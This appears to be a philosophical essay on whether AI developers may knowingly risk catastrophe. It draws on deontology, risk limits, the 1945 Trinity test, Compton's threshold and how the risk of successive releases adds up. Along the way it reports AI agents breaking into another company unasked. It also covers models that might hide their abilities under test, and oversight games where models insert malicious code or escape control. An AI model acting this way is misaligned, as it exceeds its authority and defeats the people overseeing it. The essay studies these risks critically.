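# Deontological constraints on building advanced AI: whether a developer may knowingly risk catastrophe

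## Moral constraints, and the risk AI developers say they are taking

Deontology is the family of ethical views on which morality requires or forbids some acts regardless of the good that would come of doing otherwise. It is usually contrasted with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are or can be expected to be. The difference matters for judging the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because several of the people who run them have said publicly that the technology might kill or disempower humanity. A consequentialist will weigh that danger against the benefits, while a deontologist must first ask whether building such a system breaks a duty owed to the people it endangers, and whether any benefit could excuse the breach.

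In the standard illustration, five hospital patients will die without new organs, and a sixth, in for a routine check, has organs that match all five. If a surgeon kills the sixth patient for those organs, five people live and one dies. Most people think it would be wrong for her to do it. A consequentialist can often agree, because of what would happen to hospitals once the public found out, but then whether the killing is wrong depends on the public finding out. A deontologist holds that the surgeon acts wrongly even if nobody ever learns of it.

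### Constraints and duties

Robert Nozick gave the best-known modern account of such rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He noted that a moral theory can make respect for rights a goal, so that people should act to minimise the total number of violations. Or it can treat rights as "side constraints", limits on how a person may treat others in pursuit of any goal, which hold even when breaking them would do more good. The two views conflict when one violation would prevent several. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless a sheriff hangs one innocent man. The sheriff should hang him if the goal is to minimise wrongful killings, but may not if the rule against killing the innocent is a constraint, because a constraint limits what the sheriff himself does, and the five killings would be the mob's.

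Many philosophers find this paradoxical, because if wrongful killing is so bad, it seems we should keep it as rare as possible. Nozick answered that each person is separate and has only one life. When the sheriff sacrifices one man to save five, that man loses his life and other people benefit. There is no larger being who both suffers the loss and receives the gain.

Nozick declined to say whether constraints hold even when breaking them would prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Absolutists think nobody may ever break a constraint, however much is at stake. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) describes this view as giving constraints strict precedence, so that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. Threshold deontologists think a constraint may be broken to prevent a large enough harm. On their view, the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but perhaps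 she may kill one to save a city. This fits most people's reactions to extreme cases, though its defenders have trouble explaining why the threshold should be one number of lives rather than the next.

The threshold view's exception was meant for cases in which a few people suffer so that very many escape, but advanced AI puts the very many in danger too. This complicates a developer's argument that the stakes have passed the threshold because AI will prevent millions of deaths from disease, or because a careless rival would otherwise build it first. The threshold also doesn't settle how probable a forbidden harm may be before an act becomes wrong. That probability, the risk limit, is a separate quantity, and a bare rule against killing doesn't specify it either.

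Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose work underlies most of this tradition, distinguished perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person or not to make a promise you intend to break, binds on every occasion. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, leaves people some choice about whom to help, when and how much. Where the two conflict, the perfect duty takes precedence. Much of the case for building AI is that it would help people. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes that case partly from his own life in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On Kant's scheme that is a serious reason to build AI, but it cannot justify killing. An important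 question is therefore whether exposing people to a chance of death breaches the duty not to kill them, or only some weaker duty to take care.

Kant derived his duties from one principle, which he stated in several ways. The universal-law formula tells people to act only on principles they could want everybody to act on. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everybody did the same, nobody would believe such promises. The humanity formula tells people never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end, a being with purposes of their own. A customer may use a baker to get bread, because the baker has agreed to the exchange. The surgeon who takes the sixth patient's organs uses him merely as a means. Later deontologists have often been less strict. In 1930, W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, not injuring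 people and helping them, and thought that the weightier duty in a particular case could override the others.

### Why an AI's goals may go wrong

Developers worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from those its developers or humanity want it to have. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing out the goals line by line. Barrington points out that nobody can give a complete list of what people care about, and that even with such a list it would be hard to design a training objective that covered it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that a system may also use dangerous or illegal means to pursue a goal its developers did set. More intelligence would not obviously help. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025)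 bases this point on two theses from earlier writers: that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. He adds that existing systems already misbehave in experiments even though their developers try to prevent it. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to correct such a system once it had the wrong goals.

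By late 2026, AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They also help solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they work for long stretches on their own. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 agents at OpenAI broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

### What developers have said

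On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta was the notable absence among large developers, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*. The signatories gave no probability of extinction and did not commit to building anything more slowly.

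Some individuals have gone further and estimated the probability of catastrophe. That same month Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, as Bove reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The range comes from CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, a weak source because it is an undated summary on a cryptocurrency site, but Amodei repeated the upper figure in September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports him giving a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes the bad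 outcomes to include severe misuse and threats to the systems society runs on, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction alone. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, according to Axios, and has said that if AI turns out badly he would at least like to be alive to see it.

The warnings grew blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His claim was narrower than some headlines suggested. In a follow-up reported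 in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*, Hubinger said that current models pose low risk and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve their own successors.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm would try. The attack hurt no one, but he thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits to the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and seeking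 coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The plan would not halt training. Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states, "while building it too fast is reckless".

In law, recklessness means knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk to others. AI developers' own statements about the risk help to establish that they are acting knowingly. A chemist who poisons a river with a compound that everyone believed harmless may have done nothing wrong. But a chemist who said beforehand that there was a fair chance of poisoning the town downstream cannot plead ignorance, and has to argue that the risk was justified.

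Amodei has since moved away from single figures. He told CNN that he "used to talk in that way" because it was easy (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*). In the same interview, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could*, he said that one number makes the danger sound like a roll of the dice. He said the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments take the right path, and possibly higher than the usual estimates if they take the wrong one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that careful choices can make the risks "very small", that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

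How much does this change? The overall chance of disaster is the chance on each path, weighted by how likely the world is to take that path:

P(disaster) = P(right path) × P(disaster on the right path) + P(wrong path) × P(disaster on the wrong path)

As an invented example, if the right path has a 60 percent chance and carries a 1 percent risk, and the wrong path has a 40 percent chance and carries a 30 percent risk, the total risk is 12.6 percent. So somebody can think the right path is very safe and still believe the present course is dangerous. Amodei replies that a person deciding what to do should not treat his own future choices as luck. That seems right for Anthropic's conduct, but less so for the conduct of rival companies and governments, which Anthropic can influence but does not control.

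All of these figures are personal judgements. There are no past superintelligences whose failures could be counted, and the estimates concern different events over different periods, so averaging them would mean little. Häggström, who puts the present risk in double digits, concedes that others can contest this, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Some researchers think the risk is negligible. The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the 2023 statement appeared. Some people also question the motive behind the warnings. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and in September 2026 the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the talk could be "PR and marketing" ahead of stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon denied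 this and said that senior people voice more fear in private than to the press.

Even if the sceptics are right about AI, that does not clear the developers. A bus driver who believes a bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing and drives his passengers over it anyway has acted badly, even if the bridge is sound. Philosophers disagree about whether he has wronged the passengers in that case, but his belief is enough to make his conduct reckless unless he had a very good reason to cross. If developers do not believe their own warnings, they are deceiving the public, which Kant would condemn on other grounds.

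### The questions for developers

A separate debate is about whether AI systems should themselves follow deontological rules. Barrington argues that absolute prohibitions trained into a system would guard against the worst results of misalignment. But D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI that follows standard deontology would not necessarily be especially safe.

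How small must the chance of killing everyone be before an AI developer may take it? Physicists faced a version of that question in 1945, before the first atomic test. If a company may take a small risk once, may it take another with each new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 after GPT-4? The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery, but most of humanity has not consented to the risk, as a surgical patient can. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI had to decide whether to continue training that might do harm it foresaw but did not intend. Some writers would accept AI as humanity's replacement, and it is not obvious whom extinction would wrong in that case. The investor Marc Andreessen calls delaying AI a form of murder, which raises the question of whether failing to prevent deaths is as bad as causing them. Anthropic has defended building AI on the ground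 that others will build it anyway, but it also once pledged to pause if its safeguards fell short, so one must ask whether competition can justify breaking a promise as well as taking a risk. An engineer who joins such a company must ask when helping makes her complicit. Lawmakers must choose whether to ban the most dangerous systems outright or set conditions for building them.

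## The Trinity test of 1945: how small a chance of killing everyone is small enough?

In 1942, when a small group of physicists was working in Berkeley on plans for an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked the others what such a bomb would do to the air. A hot enough explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air until nuclei there fused too. If the reaction kept going, it would burn through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was there and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

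Both men feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided they had to press ahead and would try to measure the danger as they went.

### The calculations

Bethe worked on the problem himself and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave it to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos for a fuller treatment. The physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy at each temperature with how fast the hot air would radiate it away, since the reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than it lost it. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the most dangerous value, and they still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but reaching the worrying temperatures would have required bombs that "greatly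 exceed the bombs now under consideration", according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument. The air around an atomic bomb reaches about one million degrees, but hydrogen takes billions of years to burn even at the centre of an ordinary star, where the temperature is about 20 million. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", though he thought physicists must repeat the analysis before testing any improved design.

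The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe said he never thought about the atmosphere that day. He was worried that a component he had helped design would fail.

Konopinski, Teller and C. Marvin set out the results in a report dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but in their last sentence they wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work "highly desirable". Häggström quotes this sentence as evidence that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. His point is a little weaker because the sentence was written after the test, and because the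 physicists were also considering much larger bombs that did not yet exist. Still, they probably had no better experimental evidence before the test than they did a year after it.

Häggström sees a parallel in what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4 in 2023. The company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that fully characterising these risks would take further research, and released it. But the physicists were better placed than OpenAI because they could calculate from a well-tested theory of how nuclei react, while nobody has a comparable theory of what goals an AI system will acquire in training.

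### Compton's three in a million

The best-known threshold comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959. By her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She wrote that calculation put the chance slightly lower and the project continued.

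Bethe rejected this completely. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his own calculations nor Konopinski's. The 1946 report partly supports Bethe, because it compares energy gains with energy losses and contains no probability of ignition. Later writers disagree on the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal.

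Bethe was right about nitrogen. The Soviet Union's largest bomb, tested in 1961, was about 1,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs combined, according to Inside Science, and the air did not ignite. But anyone deciding whether to allow a test also has to consider the chance that the physicists have made a mistake. Suppose the calculation had a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, and ignition had a one in a thousand chance if it did. The overall risk would then be about one in a million, even if the calculation showed that ignition was impossible. Bethe himself once put it more cautiously, telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

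Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out any chance, yet in the same article Compton sets a limit of three in a million and goes ahead once the estimate falls below it. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative. About 2.3 billion people were alive that year, so even a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

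### Any risk, or only certainty?

It is hard to believe in an inviolable rule against killing without something like Compton's threshold, because, as Barrington points out, the two simplest readings of the rule both fail. If the rule forbids any chance of killing, nobody may drive to the supermarket, because every trip might kill a pedestrian. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, a man may load five chambers of a six-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder and fire at a stranger.

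Neither version is useful for judging AI. The any-risk version forbids a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, but it also forbids crossing the street. Häggström notes that even crossing the street has some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. The only-certainty version allows a developer to take a one-in-a-million chance, a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

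In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked how slight a probability of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. One answer he considered was that an act violates a person's rights if the harm multiplied by its probability reaches some set value. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so that value can't be higher than the harm of losing a penny. If dying is a billion times as bad as losing a penny, then a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone violates her rights, and even a short drive carries more risk than that. Nozick found it hard to imagine how the tradition could draw the line in a principled way. He also discussed letting people take risks if they compensate anyone they harm, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

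### Where to set the limit

The simplest answer is a fixed risk limit. We choose a probability, ignore any chance of killing below it and forbid any chance above it. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, which he calls his "Faust parameter", because humanity faces other dangers and AI might save us from them. A one-in-a-million chance is well below that limit and a 10 percent chance is well above it. Ten percent is a realistic case to test because it is the low end of the 10 to 20 percent chance that Geoffrey Hinton gives of AI wiping out humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders was still citing Hinton's estimate in late 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

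A fixed limit ignores how many people would die. Barrington objects that if we treat all small probabilities as zero, a small risk to one person counts the same as a small risk to a billion. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because decision theorists dispute whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Even so, a limit that treats one death and eight billion alike is hard to defend. It would also apply to each new model separately, so the total risk could add up.

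Barrington also objects that when every option exceeds the limit, a fixed-limit view requires people to choose the one with the smallest risk of killing, whatever else is at stake. They would have to reject a very slightly riskier option even if it would cure billions of headaches.

A limit that falls as the harm grows deals better with numbers. In its simplest form, the highest permissible probability is

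p = k / N

where N is the number of people who would die and k is the highest number of deaths, on average, that an act may risk. Suppose we set k at one in ten thousand. A driver may then take a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing one pedestrian, which is far more than an ordinary trip carries, while the man with the revolver may not fire. For an act that might kill eight billion people, the limit is about one in 80 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance is 80 million times too high, and 10 percent is not close. Compton's three in a million would have failed too.

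Safety regulators already demand very low risks for much smaller disasters. According to Engels and colleagues, the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep the chance of core damage below one in ten thousand a year, even though core damage might not kill anyone.

No scientist could show that a new technology meets a limit of one in 80 trillion, since the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger. We could choose a higher k, or let the limit fall more slowly as the number of people at risk grows, but we would still face Nozick's problem of finding a principled figure. Some deontologists would also object to adding up the deaths. Each person on Earth would face only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, no worse than many everyday risks, and on Nozick's view nobody suffers the combined harm. But I think a person who kills eight billion people wrongs every one of them,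 which is a reason to be more careful than when one life is at risk, even if we don't treat humanity as one large victim.

Another answer is to set no cutoff, but to multiply the wrong of killing by the chance that it will happen and weigh the result against the good the act would do. Suppose that killing one person is as bad as failing to save a hundred. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone counts as 8,000 killings, so the act would have to save at least 800,000 lives. A 10 percent chance counts as 800 million killings, so the act would have to save 80 billion lives, ten times the world's population. Even if killing were only ten times as bad as failing to save, a developer would have to save everyone alive to justify a 10 percent risk. If killing were no worse than failing to save, 800 million lives would be enough, and someone who shares Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases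 might claim that AI could save that many.

Discounting a killing by its probability doesn't help an absolutist, however. If no amount of good can outweigh a killing, none can outweigh a millionth of one, so she may not drive. A threshold deontologist can give killing a finite weight, but then enough good can always justify the risk. If he may kill one person to save a hundred, then the man with one bullet in six chambers may fire at a stranger to save 17 other people, which many deontologists would reject.

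Barrington tries to defend absolutism by combining discounting with a cutoff. On his view, a person estimates how many killings an act risks on average, then rounds to the nearest multiple of some unit. Benefits matter only in choosing between acts that are equal after rounding. The risk of an ordinary drive rounds to zero, so convenience can justify it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone counts as about 8,000 killings, so no benefit can justify it if a safe alternative exists. Where every option is terrible, two nearly equal risks will usually round to the same number, and the one that cures the headaches can be chosen. This is better than a fixed limit in both respects. But Barrington says only that the context determines the size of the unit, and choosing the unit is much the same problem as choosing a limit.

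Any rule that sometimes ignores a risk of killing also has an odd result, which Barrington illustrates with an example. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save. If he knew the next chamber was loaded, he would be forbidden to pull the trigger, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to. Yet if a 1 percent risk is small enough to ignore, the lives he might save give him enough reason to pull it. He should therefore do something that he knows would be wrong if he had all the facts. Barrington accepts this and argues that absolutists are not irrational.

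These disagreements matter a good deal when the risk is one in a million, but very little when it is 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone is five times Aaronson's limit, which many people already find shockingly high, and it is far above any plausible limit that gets lower as the number of deaths rises. Discounting permits such a risk only if killing is not much worse than failing to save, which most deontologists deny. A developer who believes the risk is 10 percent therefore can't defend taking it by saying that nobody knows exactly where the limit is.

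### Decker's charge of hypocrisy

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the essayist Nicholas Decker argues that a deontologist would struggle to oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work) "without hypocrisy". We risk killing people when we drive to work or pass on the flu, and somebody who plays outside might catch the disease that ends humanity. Decker concludes that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself, and that a deontologist who starts arguing about which numbers to believe has "acceded to consequentialism".

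Decker is right that everyday life refutes a ban on all risk, but a rule that sets a numerical limit is still a rule. A driver who must stay below 20 miles an hour outside a school may not go faster because he is late for an important meeting, even if the meeting would do more good than the extra speed would do harm. A consequentialist thinks good results can justify any level of risk, while a deontologist with a risk limit thinks they cannot justify exceeding it. A person can also drive to work and object to Russian roulette without hypocrisy. An ordinary drive carries perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody else, which is a million times smaller than 10 percent, and that comparison leaves out how many people would die. Drivers also put one another at roughly equal risk and share the benefits of the roads.

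His example of the disease is harder to answer, because the chance of killing everyone is tiny, but so is the limit of one in 80 trillion. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, for something like a quadrillion days in total, and none of them started a disease that wiped out humanity. So the chance per person per day is probably not much higher than one in a quadrillion, which is below the limit. This estimate is rough, because air travel has changed how diseases spread, and nobody would be around to make the estimate if humanity had died out. But superintelligence has no track record, because nobody has built it.

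### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors, including Engels, proposed a "Compton constant" for AI, modelled on the number in Buck's story. It is the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control, and Tegmark wants the companies to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

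Their paper is a first step towards such a calculation. The researchers had AI models compete in four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. In one, the opponent hides malicious code in a program, and in another it tries to escape from a fictional AI company. They used the results to rate the models, as in chess, and then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain fails if any link fails, so three links that each work 90 percent of the time give a chain that works only 73 percent of the time. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. When the final system was that far ahead of the first overseer in general ability, the predicted success of oversight ranged from 9.4 percent in the escape game to 51.7 percent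 in the debate game. The debate figure is also unimpressive, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

These results are not estimates of the Compton constant, because the games are simple and the researchers had instructed the models to misbehave. The results suggest that the same method could produce a real estimate with more realistic tests. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own estimate of the constant is about 90 percent. The constant measures the chance of losing control rather than the chance of deaths, so applying the duty not to kill would still require knowing how likely an escaped system is to kill people.

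No AI company appears to have published a Compton constant by late 2026. In July, gcoleman86 (2026) wrote in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* that none had, but a personal newsletter is weak evidence on its own. Executives have given percentages in interviews, but without a published calculation. Even after a careful calculation, a company would still have to decide how high a probability would make it stop, which Compton, in Buck's account, had decided before he saw the result.

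## The release of GPT-5: when small risks add up

Häggström dated his paper 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. He begins by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no, and Häggström thinks Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had even more reason to hold back GPT-5, in case it turned out to be both able and inclined to take control of the world from humans.

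Häggström admits that the driver's case differs from Altman's, but he thinks each difference strengthens the case for restraint. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. AI might do far more good than the drive, but it might also kill far more people. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman asked almost none of the people he might endanger.

The missing odds and the larger stakes are less decisive than he suggests. The true risk might be far below 1 percent as well as far above it, so not knowing it counts against a release only if the developer has to prove that the release is safe. As for the stakes, suppose two billion taxis, each with four people aboard, all jump bridges at once. Eight billion lives are at risk, but each passenger still gains five minutes for a 1 percent chance of dying, so the trade is no worse than before. AI is different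 because everyone would die together. The taxis would kill about 80 million people and leave survivors who could ban the practice, but nobody would recover from extinction.

Developers answer that they test their models before release. Under the first version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, testers rated the danger of a model's abilities in four areas: breaking into computers, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting on its own. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating, which determined whether OpenAI could release it.

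Häggström argues that passing such tests guarantees little. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do, and in 2025 OpenAI listed this among the abilities it did not yet test for. Testers also have to run a model to test it, so a model that was good at manipulating people could manipulate them. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without "meaningful guarantees" that it won't kill everyone.

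No guarantee can be certain, but one can still be meaningful. We let people sell cars even though nobody can test a car in every situation. Deception is a more serious problem, because more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. When Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less under test, researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on the open road. If a superintelligence behaved well only under test, everyone might be dead before anyone could check how it behaved elsewhere.

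### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he said he might accept a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, which he called his "Faust parameter", so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. These included whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, what came before the Big Bang, and why there is anything at all.

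The reason Häggström reports, that AI might save us from other dangers, is closer to what Aaronson wrote a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. Some readers had taken the 2 percent as his estimate of the risk, and he explained that it was the risk he would accept. He then estimated the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2 percent. He thought the race about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

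A consequentialist can conclude that those two chances roughly cancel, but a deontologist can't offset one with the other because she thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them. Curiosity is an even weaker justification for the risk. Hardly anyone would accept a 2 percent chance of killing one unwilling stranger to settle the Riemann Hypothesis.

Aaronson has since moved towards the pessimists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post named after a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he conceded that he had not seen as far ahead as they had and that "the least I can do is update". This update concerns how dangerous AI is, which is a separate question from how much danger he would accept.

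Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far below the present risk. He could have argued for a very low one by counting future people. If 10 million billion people might live on Earth in future, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means losing 10 billion lives on average, rather than 8,000. But he calls this a detour, since AI might kill the people alive now.

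He also warns against using the parameter to judge releases one at a time. Aaronson would accept a 2 percent risk once, in exchange for all the answers. A company that takes a 2 percent risk with GPT-5 takes the same risk for just one model, and it will want to release GPT-6 as well.

### Thirty-five releases

Suppose each release has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, and the chances are independent. Humanity survives one release with probability 0.98, two with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and so on. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is therefore

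P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

At 2 percent per release, the cumulative risk of extinction is 18 percent after ten releases, passes one half at the thirty-fifth, and reaches 87 percent by the hundredth. Häggström likewise writes that after "a few dozen releases" we would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk for 35 releases down to 2 percent, the risk from each could be no more than about one in 1,700.

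But the risks are probably not independent. Companies train successive models in similar ways, so many releases may be safe or dangerous together, depending on whether the method reliably produces safe goals. In an invented example, there is a 50 percent chance that the method works and no release is dangerous, and a 50 percent chance that it fails and every release carries a 4 percent risk. The first release still has a 2 percent risk overall, but the total over 35 releases is 38 percent, rather than the 51 percent it would be if the risks were independent. In the extreme case, if the first release is safe, all the others are too, and the total stays at 2 percent.

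In this example, each safe release is also evidence that the method works. After ten safe releases, the chance that the method fails drops from 50 to 40 percent, and the risk from the next release is 1.6 percent. After 35, that risk is under 0.8 percent. A developer could fairly say that a good record makes the next model safer to release.

That argument works only if the next model is much like the previous ones, but companies build new models to be more capable. If thirty people have walked safely across a frozen lake, the next walker can be fairly confident that the ice will hold, but someone driving a truck can't. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each release, each of the first five releases has a risk below 2 percent and their combined risk is just over 3 percent, while the sixth has a risk of 3.2 percent on its own.

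Neither GPT-5 nor any later model has caused the catastrophe Häggström feared. This is only weak evidence against him, because he never said that GPT-5 would probably end the world. If ten releases had each carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would still have had an 82 percent chance of surviving them all. He also wrote, before GPT-5 came out, that AI had done no society-wide damage mostly because the models were not yet capable enough. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that he was right to worry about what more capable systems would be inclined to do, though the agents came nowhere near taking over the world.

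### The two skiers

Accumulation is also a problem for the theory of risk limits. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) used it to argue that an absolutist cannot rely on such a limit. In their example, two skiers are coming down separate mountains, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people below. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You may shoot a skier who intends to kill the people below, but you have an absolute duty not to shoot one who doesn't know he is about to kill them.

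Suppose the limit is 5 percent, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The limit allows each shooting on its own. But if you shoot both skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent, so you may not shoot both, even though shooting both is just shooting one and then the other.

There is no contradiction in permitting either of two acts but not both, just as a man may marry either of two women but not both. A contradiction arises if you must save the ten people whenever you are permitted to. Then you must shoot the skier on the left, you must shoot the skier on the right, and you must not shoot both, and nobody can obey all three instructions. A developer can usually avoid this conflict because nobody has a duty to release a chatbot, so a limit on risk can allow either of two releases but not both. The conflict returns for a developer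 who claims that it must release every model it safely can because delay leads to deaths.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the limit by arguing that constraints protect individual people. Each skier can object to being shot when there is a 4 percent chance that he is innocent. But no combined person made up of both skiers exists to object to the 7.84 percent chance that at least one is innocent, so on their view you may shoot both. Similarly, criminal courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years, but few of us think this makes every trial wrong.

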